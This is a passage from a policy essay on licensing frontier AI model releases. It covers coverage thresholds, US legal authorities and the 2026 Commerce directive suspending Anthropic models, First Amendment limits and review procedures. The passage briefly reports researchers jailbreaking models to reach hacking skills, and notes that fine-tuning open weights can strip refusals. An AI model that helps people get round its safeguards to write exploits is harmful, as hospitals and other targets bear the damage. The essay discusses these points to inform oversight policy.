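If the test for which models need permission is secret, a developer can't tell on its own whether its model is covered. Under the voluntary review that Executive Order 14409 set up in June 2026, officials use classified benchmarks to decide which models to cover. A developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, which probably means handing over the model. It can ignore the question while the review is voluntary. But if releasing a covered model without permission became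 a crime, a developer could commit it without being able to tell on its own that the law applied.

De Mooy accepts that some of the technical detail should stay classified. She proposes a public screen before the classified test, as in American export controls. For decades, the US government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that trigger an export review while keeping its assessment methods secret. Under her proposal, Sedge would check Plover against a published figure for compute or capability. If Plover fell below that figure, Sedge could release it. Otherwise, officials would run the classified test to decide whether Plover needed a full review.

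The public screen has to be stricter than the secret test. Suppose officials would hold back any model that scored 50 or higher on the secret test, and published a similar test as a screen. Some models that score 45 in public will score 55 in secret, so a screen set at 50 would miss them. A screen set at 35 would catch most of them, but the government would also have to test more models that turn out to be harmless. That may be acceptable if the secret test takes days, but not if it takes a month.

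De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict before training finishes whether they will face a review. They can predict this from the amount of compute they plan to use, but not from a capability screen, because the finished model isn't available to test yet. This is a good reason to keep a compute figure in the screen, even though compute is a poor measure of danger.

### The developer's revenue

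Revenue is the easiest trigger to check because it appears in accounts and tax returns, which an official can read without understanding the model. The FRONTIER Act also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so Larch could not avoid the trigger by moving Heron into a small subsidiary.

Revenue thresholds are weak because revenue doesn't measure how capable a developer's models are. A firm with several billion dollars from investors could train a very capable model, use it internally and sell nothing, which would keep it below every revenue threshold in the table. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a frontier developer if it passed 10²⁶ operations, but it would not have the large-developer duties to register and to report on the risks of internal use. Those duties would be especially useful for a firm that works in private.

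Revenue thresholds also become less useful as training gets cheaper. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the threshold in California and New York. A threshold based on a company's value has the advantage of counting investors' money, and Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework doesn't define "AI company". Revenue is a reasonable way to decide who can afford an audit or a large fee, but a bad way to judge whether a model might attack hospitals.

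### Matching the best models

A relative test covers any model that comes close to the best available. It should keep the regulator's workload fairly steady, as in Kumar and Manning's forecast, because the threshold rises as the best models improve.

As the frontier advances, the rule eventually stops covering models that are still dangerous. Suppose it covers any model within five points of the leader on Epoch's index, and the frontier rises by 14 points a year. The rule would stop covering today's leading model after a little over four months. Larch could avoid the rule by waiting until a rival model led Heron by more than five points and then publishing Heron's weights.

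An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to avoid this by tying the comparison to a single year. It covered models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained on that much compute in 2024. The performance test would have covered efficient models without exempting old ones. But *Legal Considerations* reports that the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer, so developers might have had to compare their models with one that nobody had trained. The final version of the bill replaced the performance test with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

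Under a moving test, a developer also needs to know how good its rivals' models are, including any they have not released. The regulator could solve that by publishing a reference score each month.

*Legal Considerations* discusses a related approach that covers models regulators don't yet understand. American chemical law is somewhat similar, in that a manufacturer needs a licence for any substance not on the government's list of known ones. A model would leave the covered group once officials were familiar with its risks, which is a better reason than a rival's progress. However, someone would have to decide what counts as familiar, and knowing that Heron can attack hospitals would be no reason to stop requiring permission for it.

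### Changed models and internal use

Whichever test the regulator chooses, the model it approves will soon change. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a new report after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria.

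This definition focuses on deployment, so it is less clear whether Larch would have to treat Heron as a new model after training it for another month and offering it through the same service. Larch might claim that nothing substantial had changed. In a permission regime, the official could avoid the argument by running a short standard test on every version and requiring fresh permission when the score rises by more than a set amount. She should also require fresh permission whenever Larch wants to publish the weights, even if the model hasn't changed, because she can't undo the release.

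Other firms may also fine-tune Heron if they can get its weights. Companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Fine-tuning falls between using a model and training one, and it is unclear whether the original developer's compute would count toward the fine-tuning firm's total. The final version of SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model itself if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Those thresholds are generous, since much cheaper fine-tuning could remove Heron's refusals.

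The FRONTIER Act treats related models more strictly in an emergency. If the Commerce Secretary suspended Heron, the order would by default also cover altered versions of it and any later model, whatever its size, whose training relied substantially on Heron's outputs. But the order would bind only Larch, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. Someone with no ties to Larch who had independently distilled Heron could carry on. A permission regime could use the same rule for related models from the start, so that refusing permission for Heron also held back Larch's smaller versions until someone had tested them.

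Internal use needs separate rules. The FRONTIER Act counts a model as soon as its developer uses it in commerce, and requires large developers to send the government a summary of the risks of internal use, normally every three months. Larch's staff used Heron for only two months before the planned release, so the first summary could arrive after the public had the model. The official can act during those months only if Larch notifies her when internal use begins.

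A harder problem, which De Mooy raises, is that developers increasingly combine several models into one system with tools and access to outside services, and the system may be able to do things that no single model can. The compute definitions above all apply to one model at a time, so the official could approve each model without ever reviewing the combined system.

### Four models compared

Suppose four new models can write working attacks on hospital software. Heron is Larch's flagship, and Wren is a cheaper model that Larch distilled from it. Plover comes from Sedge, the start-up. Curlew comes from Alder, a foreign company that plans to publish its weights.

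| | Heron | Wren | Plover | Curlew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Cost of that compute | $400 million | $20 million | $70 million | $150 million |
| Developer's annual revenue | $8 billion | $8 billion | $20 million | $300 million |
| Developer's AI spending over 36 months | $20 billion | $20 billion | $400 million | $1.5 billion |
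| Score on a general index | 160 | 156 | 157 | 152 |

In the next table, "on paper" means that Curlew fits the definition but its developer is outside the country and may ignore it.

| Rule | Heron | Wren | Plover | Curlew | Source of the deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁶ operations (the state laws, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act) | Yes | No | No | On paper | Developer |
| Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue (large developers in California, New York and the draft) | Yes | No | No | No | Developer and its accounts |
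| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Yes | No | No | On paper | Developer and its accounts |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Yes | No | No | No | Developer and its accounts |
| New York's 2025 version, with distillation | Yes | Yes | No | On paper | Developer |
| Over 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | On paper | Developer |
| Over $500 million in revenue, any model | Yes | Yes | No | No | Accounts |
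| Can attack hospital software | Yes | Yes | Yes | On paper | Whoever tests it |
| Within five points of the best model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Test scores for all leading models |
| As good as a 10²⁶ model of 2024 (early SB 1047) | Yes | Probably | Probably | On paper | Developer's estimate |

The compute threshold that American legislators favour covers Heron but not Wren or Plover, although all three can do the same damage. A revenue threshold covers Wren but not Plover, because Larch's revenue is above it and Sedge's is below. The EU's lower compute threshold covers all three models, but it would also cover dozens that can't carry out attacks.

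A workable rule would therefore use the lower line only as a public screen. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or scoring above a published level on a hacking test, would go to the government for a short classified test with its safeguards switched off. Only models that failed this test would need a full review. Officials would need the power to move both lines within weeks. They should also be able to call in a model that falls below them, in case a developer finds a way to get more capability from less computing power.

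The regulator would still rely on Sedge to report Plover's compute honestly and to run the public test properly. It could check some of this after release by running its own tests on the model, and a heavy penalty would help deter false reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, similarly describes California's law as relying on companies to disclose evidence and giving public bodies the means to check it. A year after the law passed, the report still listed which companies to cover as one of the choices California had to make.

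No wording helps much with Curlew, which the official can test before its release only if Alder volunteers it.

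## Finding the legal power to stop a release

Once the official knows that Heron needs permission, she needs a law that lets her refuse it. The legislature can write one for AI, or she can find an older law that covers the release. The American government relied on an older law in June 2026. Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide on the day it received a letter from the Commerce Department, and the department lifted the restriction eighteen days later. A customer sued in the meantime but dropped the case before any ruling, so the government's claim to this power remains untested in court.

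### What the older laws reach

Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign armies and weapons programmes. The main American statute for products with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. It covers sending a controlled item abroad and revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". The law would fit fairly well if Larch sent Heron's weights to a company in Beijing, but it wouldn't apply if Larch sold access to a hacker in Ohio, because that sale would involve no export.

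BIS can control an item by publishing a rule, or it can send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often came before a wider public restriction.

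Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, allocate materials and services, and demand information from industry. President Biden used the power to demand information in 2023 to make developers report large training runs. The act could therefore help the official learn that Heron exists, but it is a poor basis for a ban. She might claim to be allocating Heron to hospitals first, but the act limits control over the civilian market to scarce materials needed for national defence, and a model that Larch can copy at will is hard to call scarce.

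The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad, he can block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so in this respect the act suits a hosted model better than export controls do. But the act forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, and that ruling will make officials more cautious about other ambitious uses of it.

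The table applies these laws to five things Larch might do with Heron. The entries are estimates, because courts have decided almost none of these questions.

| What Larch does | Export controls | Defense Production Act | Emergency economic powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Heron internally | Only where foreign staff can reach the weights | Reporting only | Probably not |
| Sells hosted access to Americans | No | Doubtful | No |
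| Sells hosted access to foreigners | Disputed | Doubtful | Possibly |
| Sends the weights to a firm abroad | Probably | Doubtful | Possibly |
| Publishes the weights for anyone | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably not |

Export rules exempt software that its developer has already made widely available. This is why the table shows the older laws to be weakest against publishing the weights, the one kind of release that nobody can undo. These laws also give the official no clear way to keep Heron from American customers, which she most needs to do if the hackers and the hospitals are in the same country.

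### The American case

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 prompted the White House to act, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress. The administration pulled a planned executive order on 21 May. Industry representatives had argued that a longer review period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

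President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework around it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and help choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

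Early access lasts "up to 30 days" before the developer gives the model to those other partners. Thirty days is the maximum, so Larch could offer two days. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. But the order's text sets no minimum time between the two releases, so Larch could give Heron to a few hospital suppliers on Monday and to everyone on Tuesday. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow or if the review is too short.

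The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licensing or preclearance requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, a move the Center for American Progress calls a stark contradiction. The requirement contradicted the order's policy more clearly than its text, because the disclaimer covers only that one section and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Lawyers at Larch would therefore have been wrong to read the disclaimer as a promise that nobody would block Heron.

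Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the "is informed" letter on 12 June, covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released shortly before. Anthropic needed a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company said it had no technical way to block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

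Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 30 June, when Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

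Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and officials had asked it to start with a small group of partners, whose names OpenAI shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned a launch open to everyone. No statute required OpenAI to wait for the government's approval before a broad release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for one.

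Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers.

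### What has happened since

The administration then turned to self-regulation, through measures that give no official the power to stop a release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed a one-page accord on 29 September promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, and that the president announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate policy. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

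Officials have also said they would rather rely on existing law than ask for more. On 4 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the task force's vice chair, promised to set out within a week or two all the laws that already apply to AI developers. He warned that 535 legislators might otherwise write a law that could "kill the industry" (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). On 3 December the Justice Department told companies how prosecutors would judge their compliance programmes, but said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

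The only reported court challenge to the June directive came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers. It sued on 23 June, after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5, and asked the court to set the directive aside. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the company had dropped the case by 7 July because the government had withdrawn the restriction. Anthropic was not a party to the case and said publicly that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

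Anthropic did go to court over a separate decision, the Pentagon's labelling of the company as a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California found that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals panel in Washington nevertheless let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Beyond restricting the government's own purchases, the administration had also banned defence contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, including non-military ones (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). But the ban did not stop Anthropic from selling to the general public, so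 the cases leave open whether the government can block a release.

### The government's reasons and its critics

Officials acted because an American company, apparently Amazon, told them that researchers had used a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, to reach the models' hacking skills. These included finding unknown software flaws and writing exploits for them. Axios quoted an official as saying that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official also said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, possibly within a few weeks, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

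That is a respectable reason, and the official has the same one for holding back Heron. But the restriction lasted only eighteen days, and even well-staffed defenders might need two months. Anthropic also disputed the danger, saying the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models.

Transformer supports government oversight of dangerous models but called this "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Officials had acted after the release, on one company's report, with no formal test and no agreed threshold. Just Security saw no clear reason to single out Anthropic. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The Center for American Progress, one of the harshest critics, accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and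 that another administration might have done the same. It objected to a president holding such a power in secret, with no court or legislature to check him.

The charge of arbitrariness is weaker for June than for the autumn. On 12 June the order calling for a classified threshold was ten days old, and officials who believed attackers could already use the models had some excuse for not waiting. By August they had a framework. Keeping the test questions secret might still be sensible, but that doesn't explain why a developer couldn't read the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds for refusal.

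### Why developers did as they were asked

Some arithmetic makes OpenAI's decision easy to understand. Suppose Larch expects Heron to earn $10 million a day, and the official asks for a twelve-day delay, the time between GPT-5.6's preview and the report of its clearance. Agreeing costs Larch at most $120 million. If Larch refuses and the official responds by ordering Heron kept off the market for eighteen days, Larch loses $180 million. Larch should refuse unless it thinks the chance of such an order is above two in three.

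But on 12 June nobody knew that Anthropic's models would be back in eighteen days. If Larch fears an order lasting 90 days, refusal could cost $900 million, and it should agree once the chance of an order passes about 13 per cent. That threshold would be lower if it worried about losing customers for good or had government contracts to protect. A vague threat can therefore persuade a developer more effectively than a published penalty, which helps the official but makes planning harder for everyone else.

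The small number of firms also helped. The Center for American Progress counts three American developers with a clear lead, so officials could deal with each one directly. Each also had a large business that officials could interrupt. A request would work less well with fifty developers, because some would have little revenue at risk and officials might not know about others until they had released their models. It would not work at all with Alder, the foreign company in the earlier example, if Alder sold nothing in the United States.

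Whether developers agree to requests also depends on what they believe about the law. If a judge had struck down the June directive, OpenAI would have had less reason to fear one of its own. The same exposure that makes a large developer agree also makes it reluctant to sue, so a small customer, Legion, brought the case. The government ended it by giving Legion what it wanted. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked what would stop the government from restricting OpenAI in the same way, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. OpenAI announced its limited preview three days after he filed.

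### Whether the June directive was lawful

Lutnick relied on a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the danger he identified had some basis in fact, given what the models could reportedly do. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner, including Legion's Canadians. The firm knew of no precedent for that.

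The larger problem is whether anything was exported. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls and only the answer is sent to the customer. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS doesn't have it yet. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce issued an interim rule in November on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. That rule covers the use of hardware and doesn't settle whether a model's answer is an export.

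Commerce could reply that a chatbot's answers reveal the technology because they make distillation possible. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this. The rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with much effort. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

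Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an individual answer might itself count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item, such as a weapon. This would get around the problem, since the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone make.

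According to Kessler's evidence to Congress, the section on emerging technologies expressly allows interim controls by letter, but only for technologies that an interagency process has identified, with a period for public comment. A court might well have asked whether that process had identified Anthropic's models. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion's complaint argued that the directive exceeded the 2018 act.

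The government would probably have lost on its broadest claim, that letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export. It would have had a better case if it had limited the letter to the weights, but then Anthropic could have kept serving customers. The letter worked only because Anthropic couldn't tell its American users from the rest. If Larch checks passports before opening accounts, it could still sell Heron to US citizens and permanent residents under the same letter.

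Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly version, in which BIS identifies the technical features that concern it and publishes them as a temporary category of controlled items. Developers would then know in advance whether the controls applied to their models. The category would still be an export control, so it would not cover domestic sales.

### Major questions, notice and appeal

The major questions doctrine would be a further obstacle to a permanent regime. Under this doctrine, courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic or political consequence. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an obscure provision of an old law to push the whole power industry away from coal. Using an export law to require federal permission for every leading AI model looks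 similar.

The government's best reply is that the major questions doctrine does not apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied it to national security or foreign policy, where presidents usually get broad powers. But three of the six justices in the majority relied on it in the tariff case of February 2026, which involved foreign trade and a declared emergency. A single letter to one company might be too small to count as a major question, but a series of letters that together decide when every frontier model goes on sale probably would not be.

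Export law also gives developers unusually little protection. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the statute that lets people challenge federal agencies in court for acting unreasonably or without proper procedure. Larch could still argue that the official had exceeded her powers or violated the Constitution, but it would struggle to get a judge to examine whether Heron was dangerous.

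The Constitution still requires a minimum of fair procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case of a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its wind farms near a naval site. The court held that the company should have had notice of the decision, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, though it did not question the president's judgement about security. A court could apply the same reasoning to Larch, at least if the order deprived it of property such as existing customer contracts. An emergency might justify holding the hearing after the order, but is unlikely to justify having no hearing.

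Anthropic asked for more than that minimum. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement carried by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

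### Would a licensing statute survive?

A statute could solve most of these problems. Congress could expressly authorize an agency to refuse permission for a release, which would answer the major questions objection. The law could cover sales to Americans, so the government would not have to justify the restriction as an export control. It could also set out the test, the deadline, the duty to give reasons and the right to appeal. Supporters of licensing can reasonably argue that the faults of the 2026 episode came from the lack of such a law.

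Better procedure may not satisfy the First Amendment. A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech or publication before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are more hostile to such orders than to almost any other restriction on speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed a threat to national security. Several justices pointed out that Congress had not authorised such orders, so a statute would help here too, but it would not settle whether they were constitutional.

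The Court has allowed some licensing of speech under strict conditions. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short fixed time, that the censor must prove the film unlawful, and that a judge must decide quickly. If those conditions apply to AI models, the official can't stop Heron by delaying her decision. The rules would have to either clear Heron by default at the deadline or require the official to take Larch to court before then, and a 90-day review might be too slow.

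Those conditions apply in full only to laws that regulate speech because of its content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) the Court considered park permits for large gatherings, which officials granted without regard to what anyone planned to say. The city needed standards clear enough to guide its officials, and judges had to be able to review their decisions, but the city didn't have to go to court or prove its case each time it denied a permit. A statute that let an official refuse any model she considered "contrary to the national interest" would probably fail even this easier test.

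So the statute's survival depends heavily on whether stopping a model's release counts as stopping speech. Courts have given some protection to computer code. A federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein* (1999) that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, though the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a different appeals court held that code is speech but that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does when a computer runs it. Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because programmers read source code to learn from one another and nobody reads billions of numbers that way.

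The argument for protection as speech is stronger for a model's answers, because Larch's decisions about how Heron should respond resemble an editor's work, and customers have their own right to receive information. Courts have only begun to consider this argument. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

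The reason for refusing permission may therefore matter more than the procedure. If the official refuses Heron because it can break into a hospital network, she is regulating what the software does, and the government should have a good chance of winning in court. If she refuses it because it explains how to grow a dangerous virus, she is objecting to what it tells people. That danger may be greater, but the refusal would be harder to defend under the Constitution, because the same facts would be protected in a textbook. A refusal based on Heron's political opinions would almost certainly fail.

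The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 is encouraging for supporters of licensing. The Court upheld a law that would ban the app, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted Congress's concern about Chinese access to Americans' data. Because the law addressed who owned the platform rather than what people said on it, Congress would do well to write an AI statute around equally specific harms and to collect evidence of them first.

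Even then, a court might ask why the official had to hold back the whole model. Nearly everything Heron writes is harmless, and a ban would suppress all of it to prevent a few attacks. She would be in a stronger position if the statute let her approve Heron with conditions, such as selling it only to vetted customers until the hospitals had fixed their software. The statute would allow a full refusal only when no condition would work. Such conditions are easier to design for a hosted model. With published weights, she can't attach conditions that anyone has to obey, so she would need a full refusal more often, and the developers she refused would have a stronger claim to be publishing something.

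A statute with clear tests, short deadlines, conditional approvals and quick appeals would therefore probably survive a court challenge when applied to hosted models with dangerous hacking skills. It is much less certain to survive when applied to open weights or biological information. Legislators would be sensible to write the law so that a court could strike down the provisions on those two subjects and leave the rest in force.

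Congress would also have to pass a licensing law. As Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in November 2026. If all of them voted for the law, they would need four Republican senators to pass it. To override a veto from a president who opposes binding rules on AI, they would need eleven Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members.

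## Reviewing a model and deciding

A licensing law would also have to set out what the official does once Larch submits Heron. Two bills in Congress set different conditions for release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would make release depend on the outcome of an NSA review. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill on government testing, would require only that the developer take part. Under that bill, Heron could do badly in every test and Larch could still release it the next day, as long as the firm had cooperated.

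| | American AI Security Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | NSA, under rules from the Commerce Department | Energy Department |
| What the developer provides | Access to the model, and information on its training, safety tests and release plans | Code, training data, weights and details of training, on request |
| What release depends on | Generally, carrying out the NSA's recommendations | Taking part and providing the material |
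| Time limit | 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 | None |
| If officials run late | The developer may release | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because a firm whose model is still in testing could argue that it is already taking part.

After the June executive order, Gottheimer explained in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* why he wanted a compulsory review. He said that responsible developers had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but that nobody could trust every developer to do the same.

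Only his bill creates what *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. The regulator can insist on good tests because it won't approve a product without them, and the firm tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. A drug company also makes most of its money from its newest products, so it wants to be in good standing with the regulator when it applies for the next one. Larch would have the same incentive with Heron's successor. Under the 2025 bill, a fine of at least $1 million a day gives Larch a reason to take part, but Larch gains nothing from a better result.

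### Notice and access

The deadline has little effect unless the law specifies when the review period starts. If it starts when Larch first writes to the official, Larch could send the model on day 1 and its test records on day 25. If the official alone decides when the application is complete, she can postpone the deadline indefinitely.

American drug law has had this problem. As *Certified Safe* recounts, a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse a new drug. When Frances Kelsey reviewed the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s, she repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. She was right, because thalidomide caused birth defects. But a less scrupulous official could use the same method to block Heron for political reasons. A fairer rule would require a published list of what an application must contain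 and give the official one chance, within a few days, to say what is missing.

She then needs access to Heron itself. With ordinary customer access, her testers could learn whether they can get around Heron's refusals, but not what it could do without them. They need a version with the refusals switched off, and they may also want the weights so that they can retrain Heron or study its internals. The 2025 bill lets officials demand the weights, and NJ 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA full access. Handing over the weights would give thieves a second copy to try to steal. The testers could avoid this by working on Larch's computers, though Larch might then be able to watch what they try.

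Larch's records matter almost as much, especially those of tests that went badly. Carpenter and Ezell warn that developers may never write down some of what a regulator needs, so the law has to make Larch keep records from the start of training. *Certified Safe* also lists an enforcement problem: a firm could get approval for one model and deploy another. The official should therefore take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the file does.

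### Who has to prove what

Suppose the NSA's testers spend three weeks trying to make Heron break into a copy of a hospital network, and fail. Heron may be unable to do it, or the testers may have missed a method that a criminal will find. Larch can release Heron if the official must prove that it is dangerous, but has to wait if Larch must prove that it is safe.

Gottheimer's bill seems to put the burden of proof mostly on officials, since Larch may go ahead if the NSA recommends nothing or runs out of time. *Certified Safe* puts it on the developer, which must show that its model meets every item on an agreed list. That is reasonable in principle, because Larch built Heron, holds the evidence and will earn the profit. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm, so a strict version of this rule would block every such model. If the conditions in *Freedman*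 apply, the government would have to prove its case to a judge anyway.

It would be better to divide the burden of proof between the official and the developer. If Heron scored below a set level on the hacking tests, the official would need a specific reason to block its release. If it scored above that level, Larch would have to show that its safeguards stop attackers from using the model's hacking ability. A developer that wanted to publish the weights could rarely show this, because anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing requests.

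Larch could meet its burden by passing fixed tests or by submitting a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough for its planned use. Aircraft regulators rely heavily on fixed requirements. *Certified Safe* cites rules requiring a twin-engined airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights to last at least ten minutes. An engineer can check both, and every manufacturer knows the rules in advance. *Certified Safe* says requirements for AI should be as specific as possible, each with a reliable test. But it warns that very specific requirements can miss something important while giving "an illusion of safety assurance", and suggests that early requirements should rely more on general principles.

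A safety case can address a danger that no standard test covers. Larch might claim that outsiders can't get around Heron's refusals, and that if anyone did, its staff would notice and block them within an hour. It would give evidence for each claim, and the official's staff would challenge whichever looked weakest. But Larch chooses the argument, so a persuasive writer can make a weak case look strong. Two reviewers might also reach opposite conclusions, which makes it harder for a judge to tell whether the official treated Larch fairly.

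Fixed tests and safety cases work better together. When Airbus applied for approval of the A380, the largest passenger aircraft in the world, American regulators added 32 special conditions to the standard rules to cover its unusual features. Heron could likewise take the fixed tests for hacking and weapons, and Larch could write a safety case for anything new about the model.

### Where drug-style approval fits badly

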